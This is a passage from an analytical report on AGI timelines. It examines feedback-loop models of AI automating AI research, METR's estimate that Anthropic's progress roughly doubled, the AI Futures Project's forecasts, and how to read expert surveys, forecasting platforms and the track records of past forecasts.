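Most of the extrapolations above predict that AI will be able to do year-long tasks in 2028 or later, because they assume that each doubling takes about as long as the last. Forecasts of AGI in 2027 generally need faster progress, which they expect to come from a feedback loop in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. If the loop is weak, or if something else caused the recent acceleration, the shortest timelines lose most of their support.

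### When the loop speeds up

Economists have a standard model of innovation, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a lab needs half as much computing to train a model of the same quality. Let R be research effort and k a constant. Then:

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery, while at λ = 0.5 it adds only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

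growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

If research effort R stays constant, growth slows as A rises, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. If AI does the research and R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates only when λ exceeds β. Each doubling of A makes growth 23% faster if λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, but 19% slower if the two values are swapped. Full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" cause one.

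Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but researchers can estimate their ratio because, when growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which puts the ratio at the threshold of 1. They also cite estimates that would put it on either side of the threshold. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the ratio would be 2.1, and if it has grown 2.5-fold, an estimate that covers only part of the training process, the ratio would be 0.8.

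Fast progress alone doesn't show whether AI is speeding up AI research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a second model of the loop, in which a lab with productive research can improve its AI rapidly without self-amplification. Self-amplification can also begin before anyone sees an acceleration. If labs share improvements, the whole industry can amplify itself even when no single lab does.

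### How scarce computing can break the loop

AI researchers need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. More capable AI produces more ideas and code without increasing the number of chips available to test them.

A research project might take five days of human work and five days of waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes the human work ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 days instead of ten, so research speeds up 1.8-fold. Even if the human work took no time, the pace would only double. To speed up the whole project 1.7-fold, AI would have to make the human work almost six times faster.

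The same limit appears in the equation. If research effort depends equally on labour and computing, so that R is the square root of their product, and only labour grows with A, then λ counts for half as much. The loop accelerates only if λ/2 exceeds β, so λ/β must be above 2 rather than 1. It is unclear how far labs can replace computing with cleverer researchers. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive.

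Two other obstacles could end an acceleration after a promising start. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs, so a lab without more chips could not benefit from them. AI may also be much better at improving some parts of the process than others. If training has two stages of equal cost and AI eliminates the cost of one, efficiency doubles, but the other stage then limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt" and think it is likely.

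Progress could still continue through another feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips. This loop is slower because building a data centre takes longer than copying a program, and local opposition can block construction. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

### What METR found at Anthropic

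The best evidence about a real lab is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

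The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the summary that thezvi quotes, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

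The interval understates how much the estimate depends on METR's choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate their improvement since and favour a figure nearer 1.4. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make them a poor comparison and favour a figure nearer 1.9.

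Part of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. Infobae reports that Anthropic's own estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and that METR said its figure was higher because it included newer internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds METR's conclusion unsurprising, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. A single jump brings forecast dates forward much less than a pace that keeps rising.

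METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain and says other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI still helps mainly as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

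The two uncertainties compound. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Other combinations give very different results:

| Overall pace compared with before | If AI causes half the increase | If AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (other developers' models included) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 1.5 | 1.7 |
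| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Outsiders can't narrow this range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had submitted about 100 pages. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. METR's own staff did not fully agree, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

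Anthropic had a reason to look fast because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but its earlier statements understated its speed. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Anthropic told the public less than it told METR, which is evidence against the suspicion that it was exaggerating.

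### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The *AI 2027* scenario describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027, with superintelligence soon after. Its authors later moved to longer timelines. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029.

METR's assessment changed the forecasters' minds within days. The forecasts quoted earlier, of a probable SAR during 2027 and a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), dated 10 November. The forecasters assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they are urging the companies to slow down. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

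Taking AI's contribution to the pace of progress as 1.7, they also found that reality was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. By Naam's figures, however, the scenario overstated AI's time horizon on real work more than a hundredfold. Both could be right if AI helps researchers a great deal before it can complete their tasks alone. But the five-month figure comes from the measure on which the scenario does best, so citing it as proof that the scenario is on track is selective.

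The November forecast combines several methods:

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Extending AI's "research taste" (skill at judging which ideas to pursue) in a straight line | The recent pace continues but does not rise | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own productivity gains | Exponential growth, with accurate reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | The trend continues without further speed-up | Late 2027 |
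| Extending the gain in research speed per point on the capabilities index | Each point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Software improvements alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 in November 2026 | The surviving runs describe the real world | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Davidson's model also assumes the disputed claim that the loop can sustain itself on software alone. The straight-line method is the most useful for answering a sceptic because it gives a date of 2027 without assuming any further acceleration. It still assumes that last year's pace will hold and that research taste can be measured and extrapolated.

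The last method deserves the most caution. The AI Futures Model draws its parameters at random from ranges considered plausible, then simulates the future many times. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, less than 4% of runs had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 or more in November 2026. The February date comes from those few runs, which are the model's most extreme. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because runs that reach 1.7 in November typically climb faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in those six months.

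Lifland and colleagues looked at changes to the model's parameters and structure to understand why its prediction was wrong, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. Until they do, throwing out the runs that failed is a temporary fix, because a model can produce the right number for the wrong reason and then be wrong again.

It is also possible that the model was right and the 1.7 is too high. If a forecaster gave that speed-up a 4% chance, and thinks METR's findings are five times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't, then by Bayes' rule they should raise the 4% to 17%. A forecaster who started at 15%, perhaps because they never fully trusted the model, should go up to 47%. The AI Futures forecasters treat the 1.7 as close to settled, which requires more confidence in METR's evidence than METR itself expresses.

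Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, reached a similar view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The feedback equation shows how this can happen. When λ exceeds β, each doubling of the pace requires the same amount of progress as the one before, so it takes half the time. If the last doubling took a year, the next takes six months, then three months, then six weeks, and infinitely many doublings fit into twelve months. No real process could complete that series, but it could reach superintelligence without doing so. Cotra discussed her post with Kokotajlo and Lifland, so it does not independently confirm their forecast.

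### Whether rising inputs explain the acceleration

More staff, money and chips would speed up research even if AI contributed nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. But these inputs can explain why progress has sped up only if they are growing faster than before.

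METR ruled out this explanation for the computing used in training, but labs also use computing to run the AI agents that help with research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The speed-up at such a lab comes partly from better models and partly from running far more of them. The agents' share of computing can't keep growing at that rate for long. For example, if it was 0.2% in January and 20% in July, it can rise only fivefold more before it reaches 100%.

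This objection weakens the forecasts, because a trend that depends partly on a one-off shift of computing towards agents will flatten once labs have made the shift. METR's measurement still holds. The extra spending would still work through AI, so it is fair to say that AI is speeding up research.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues object more fundamentally to the earlier condition, λ greater than β, because it assumes that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. They drop that assumption and ask whether AI could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition for this is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the ratio λ/β, the response of capability to efficiency, and the response of research effort to capability.

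They take λ/β to be 1, as above. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

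The observed gain appears to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Engineers surveyed for Claude Mythos Preview said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

But 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were probably growing. If the first eight points brought no improvement and the last eight brought all of it, the recent return would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues themselves say that the return has been rising and that the loop could soon become self-sustaining.

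Their paper also estimates the number a second way, which gives more reason for scepticism. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a measure of how much one better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. That measure is between 0.15 and 0.3, so running AI would have to take up between half and all of a lab's research spending for the product to reach 15%. No lab publishes its share. But the measure comes from a 2023 study, and model quality may matter much more for today's agents.

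The paper appeared in September, before METR's assessment, but the two are compatible. METR measured progress at a company whose staff and computing were growing, while Cunningham, who also works at METR, asks what would happen if that growth stopped. AI can double the pace of research and still depend on a rising supply of chips. If so, the doublings of pace would not continue on their own and Cotra's endless series would fail, though a straight-line forecast of a SAR in 2027 could still be right.

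Forecasts of TED-AI are harder to defend against this objection. METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest for AI to practise on. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in software, mathematics and similar work than across all the work people do for a living. A lab could then have a SAR while its AI was still worse than experts at work with no clear right answer. The SAR might discover how to make AI learn that work too, but a forecaster who predicts TED-AI in the same year as a SAR is assuming that this would happen within months.

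### What staff say about their own productivity

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, assigning their tasks at random to be done with or without AI. As IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* recounts, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. They used models from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to be cautious about every later survey.

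The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

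Still, the 12-fold figure is compatible with METR's much smaller figure for overall progress. In the ten-day project above, doing the accelerated part 12 times faster would cut the total to 5.4 days, an overall speed-up of less than 1.9 times. The proportions are invented, but the example shows how a huge gain for individuals can become a modest one for the lab.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-deception but creates other problems. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this means a researcher's total output has more than doubled, if each line is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with him. AI may write longer programs for the same job, and labs may now build things that weren't worth writing by hand.

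A reader who distrusts self-reports would therefore discard one of the AI Futures methods, the one that gives mid-2028, and put less weight on the 9% in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. The benchmark scores behind METR's 1.9 are unaffected. But the inference that AI caused the faster progress is weaker, because METR's published evidence for it includes interviews and surveys, and Anthropic redacted much of the other evidence.

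### Evidence a legislator could ask for

Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report, which would show whether the redacted evidence is as strong as METR implies. A committee could read it in private, which would address McCandlish's worry about helping competitors.

For the longer term, Cunningham and colleagues list figures that labs could share without giving away their methods. They include how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how labs split research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The easiest to collect are research managers' estimates of how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If the answers were 10%, 15% and 80%, research would need people and computing together, and a shortage of chips would soon limit what a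 large number of added AI researchers could do. If doubling the researchers alone brought 70% more progress, scarce computing would do much less to prevent a runaway loop.

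## Reading expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Several organisations ask large numbers of people when they expect AGI or something like it, and the headline dates run from 2028 to 2098. To interpret such a date, an adviser needs to know who answered, when they answered, which milestone the question described, what they had to assume, and how their answers were combined.

People often overlook whether a survey result is an average or a median. Suppose five researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 90%, 80%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The average is 39%, but the median is 10%. Both are fair summaries, and a newspaper could report either as what experts think.

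Averaging years instead of probabilities causes more trouble. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, let people choose any year up to 5000 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Answers from members of a Greek AI association had a median of 2050 but a mean of 2097. A few very late answers raised the mean, and nobody could offset them by choosing a year in the past.

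### AI Impacts' survey of researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. It ran its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The previous round had 2,778 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

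The sample could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the dates too early. But frontier labs now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list, so their staff are probably underrepresented. If those staff expect faster progress, the dates are too late. AI Impacts checked for bias in who replied to the 2023 survey and found that most groups replied at similar rates, but that check did not cover people who were never invited.

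The survey's main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption. It is unclear whether a treaty that halted frontier training would count as a disruption, so the result can't be treated as a forecast of what happens if governments intervene.

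Each respondent gives three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. Analysts fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first round, averaged the probabilities and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the headline date.

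That date was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that fall come from time passing, and the other 19 from respondents expecting an earlier date. But AI Impacts draws a new sample each time, and some of the change may come from different people answering. The 2024 results were also published 21 months after the survey, so respondents had not seen GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview or METR's assessment of Anthropic.

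Some of the probability also falls well before the headline date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast in the 2023 survey round reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

### One milestone, two questions

AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will become fully automatable. In the 2024 round, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than for high-level machine intelligence. That order makes little sense. Full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do all the tasks in any occupation.

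Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions concern what will be feasible, not what employers will choose to do. AI Impacts puts the two questions to different respondents, as the LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual gave contradictory answers. But both groups come from the same population, so a difference this large must come mainly from the wording. The gap also recurs across survey rounds, at 77 years in 2016, about 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

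According to Portfolio, the survey paper says it isn't clear why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and phrasing may contribute. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests and benchmarks, while "every occupation" makes them picture plumbers, nurses and judges. Whatever the reason, many researchers probably have no settled date and work one out from what the question brings to mind. The 2042 date is therefore one of at least two answers the same population would give, depending on how the question is worded.

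Researchers' answers don't always vary this much with the wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 four versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly bad outcome produced similar results, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. The gap between tasks and occupations is therefore not a reason to dismiss the whole survey.

One could try to get around the problem by pooling the two sets of answers. Adamczewski did this with the 2023 data and got a median of 2073, compared with 2047 for tasks alone and 2110 for occupations alone. His occupations date differs from the published 2116 only because he processed the answers differently. The pooled date reflects more of the uncertainty, but combining two incompatible answers doesn't show which respondents understood their question better.

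Careful readers also confuse one survey's milestone with another's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is Müller and Bostrom's definition, and it is much easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task better and more cheaply". The two surveys use the same name for different milestones, so a trend plotted from their dates would partly reflect the change of definition.

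### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

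This wave defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition hard to meet. A system that outdid top lawyers, programmers and accountants but not psychotherapists would not qualify. Neither would a system that a lab kept for its own research, because it would not be commercially available. A company could therefore use a Superhuman AI Researcher internally for some time before anything counted as AGI under this definition.

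A footnote to the same post describes the milestone differently, as a commercial system that exceeds "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The two descriptions differ by roughly the gap between levels 3 and 5 on Google DeepMind's scale. An adviser should use the wording that panelists saw, which is in the post's main text.

The panelists forecast whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

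It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. The overall chance by 2050 is:

0.8 × 50% = 40%

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when a straight line between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 62.5%. The headline year is therefore about seven years too early as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. For superforecasters, the chance by their headline year of 2047 is also about 40%. These results are approximate because the 80% and the years are separate medians that may come from different people.

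"If AGI arrives before 2100" is an assumption about the outcome itself, unlike the assumption that nobody slows down. It removes forecasts of "never" from the calculation, and a legislator can't learn from it what would happen under a different policy.

### When the answer depends on what panelists will say

The Forecasting Research Institute uses the panel's future opinion to settle the question because no official body will announce that AGI has arrived. This is practical, but AGI could exist for years before most panelists accept that it does, or they could accept it too early.

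Such answers are easy to misread, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. The institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of panelists would say that each best matched reality, but it reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the pseudonymous writer titotal, pointed out the difference. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid-progress scenario.

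The share of a panel that a forecaster expects to report rapid progress can differ greatly from the probability she gives it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects half the panel to recognise it if it happens and 5% to report it wrongly if it doesn't. She would then predict an average share of 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%.

The AGI question avoids this error because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree. But they were still forecasting a vote, and its result depends on how people read a demanding definition.

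One clear advantage of LEAP over AI Impacts' survey is that it can ask the same people the same question again. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Changes in who responded can't explain these rises, though they might if each round used a fresh sample.

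### Metaculus and a newer poll

Metaculus is a website that combines users' forecasts into a running estimate. Anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. Its two best-known AGI questions have different criteria. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median date of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on about 1,800 forecasters. The median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, based on about 1,900.

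The "weakly general" question requires a single system to do four things. It must pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a person. It must score at least 90% on a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. And it must learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

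The system has to meet every criterion, so it can't qualify until it meets the hardest one. If it had a 90% chance of passing each of four tests by some year, and the results were independent, its chance of passing all four would be only 66%. The SAT criterion also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. A frontier lab that trains on much of the web would struggle to show that it had met this limit, however good its model was at mathematics. A median of 2028 is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will run an eligible system through these tests.

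The "first general" question requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. LEAP's definition leaves out physical tasks. If robotics lags, an AI could automate most office work while the "first general" question remained open.

Metaculus's estimates can change daily, so a quoted estimate needs a date as well as the name of the question. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours reviewed five kinds of forecasters, including Metaculus, and found that every group had shortened its AGI timelines in recent years. It judged none of their forecasts especially reliable.

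The publication Cybernews ran a more recent, small online poll of researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that of 103 researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The poll defined AGI more loosely than LEAP does, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

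The first two groups make up 46.6% of respondents. That share is not the probability of AGI by October 2028, because someone who ticked "within two years" might have been only 55% sure. The middle respondent chose three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031. Since 52.4% of respondents also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% must have held that view while saying that AGI existed or would arrive within five years. With only 103 respondents, the 22.3% figure would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, even if the sample were perfectly random.

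### How much of the spread is real disagreement

| Source | Milestone | When asked | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024 | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation can be fully automated | December 2024 | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AGI, as LEAP defines it, exists | April–May 2026 | It happens before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |
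| LEAP experts, recalculated | Same | April–May 2026 | None | 40% by 2050; 50% by about 2057 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Same | April–May 2026 | It happens before 2100 | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes four tests | July 2026 | None | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | July 2026 | None | Median October 2032 |
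| Cybernews | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | October 2026 | None | Middle respondent: about 2029–2031 |

These dates span 70 years, and 56 of those years lie between the answers to two questions that AI Impacts asked the same population in the same month. Answers differ much less when different groups are asked the same question. LEAP's experts and superforecasters are three years apart on AGI, and the medians of Müller and Bostrom's four groups lay within ten years of one another. Most of the spread between headline dates therefore comes from definitions and wording.

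But those group medians hide much disagreement between individuals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. One question was whether by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. They had all read the same question, so a better definition of AGI would not have resolved their disagreement.

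Definitions also can't explain the gap between LEAP's forecasts and those of the AI Futures Project, whose members gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance by 2039 for AI that has to beat only the 90th percentile of professionals. The AI Futures Project sets the higher standard of ability, yet expects AI to meet it much sooner. LEAP's cost limit and its requirement that most panelists agree could delay its date by some years, but hardly by more than a decade.

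Some of that gap may exist because the two groups answered at different times. After METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to a comment quoted by thezvi. LEAP's panelists answered six months before the report came out. If the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panelists the AGI question again, the change in their answers would show how much of the difference was due to older evidence and how much to a different view of how AI develops.

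## Weighing forecasters and combining their estimates

When forecasters disagree about how AI will develop, and not just about what AGI means, an adviser can check how their earlier forecasts turned out. Nobody has yet correctly predicted when AGI would arrive, because it has not arrived by any demanding definition. But many forecasts about test scores, revenue and research results have come due since 2025.

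### The record since 2025

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. The table gives his main comparisons, including some forecasts he made as a member of the LEAP panel.

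| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
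| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a major open mathematics problem | Researchers' median: about 2054; Todd: 7% by December 2027 | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take years |

Todd's forecasts for the two mathematics and programming scores were too low, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that, on the curve these scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

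He has an interest in this conclusion, because he is evaluating his own work and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he also reports where he may have been too optimistic, such as in his median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026, which now looks high.

"Almost everyone" is also too broad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%. Their one large miss was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low. The choice of forecasters therefore matters, since this group was almost exactly right about FrontierMath for 2025, while Todd, already an optimist on his own panel,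 expected a lower score a full year later.

Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, one should have expected it in six to 18 months. This could mean adding up to a year to their forecasts, or multiplying them by up to three. If a company leader predicts AGI in two years, the first reading gives two to three years and the second gives two to six.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By August 2026 this anonymous website had counted only one hit among five settled predictions, which was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than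 average, and it counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss. The length of the delay is more useful for timing a law than a count of misses.

### Why a good score on benchmarks may not carry over

Forecasting a test score a year ahead is a different task from forecasting AGI, and superforecasters' skill is best documented at short range. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That result is impressive, but it is weak evidence of how accurate their forecasts for 2040 are.

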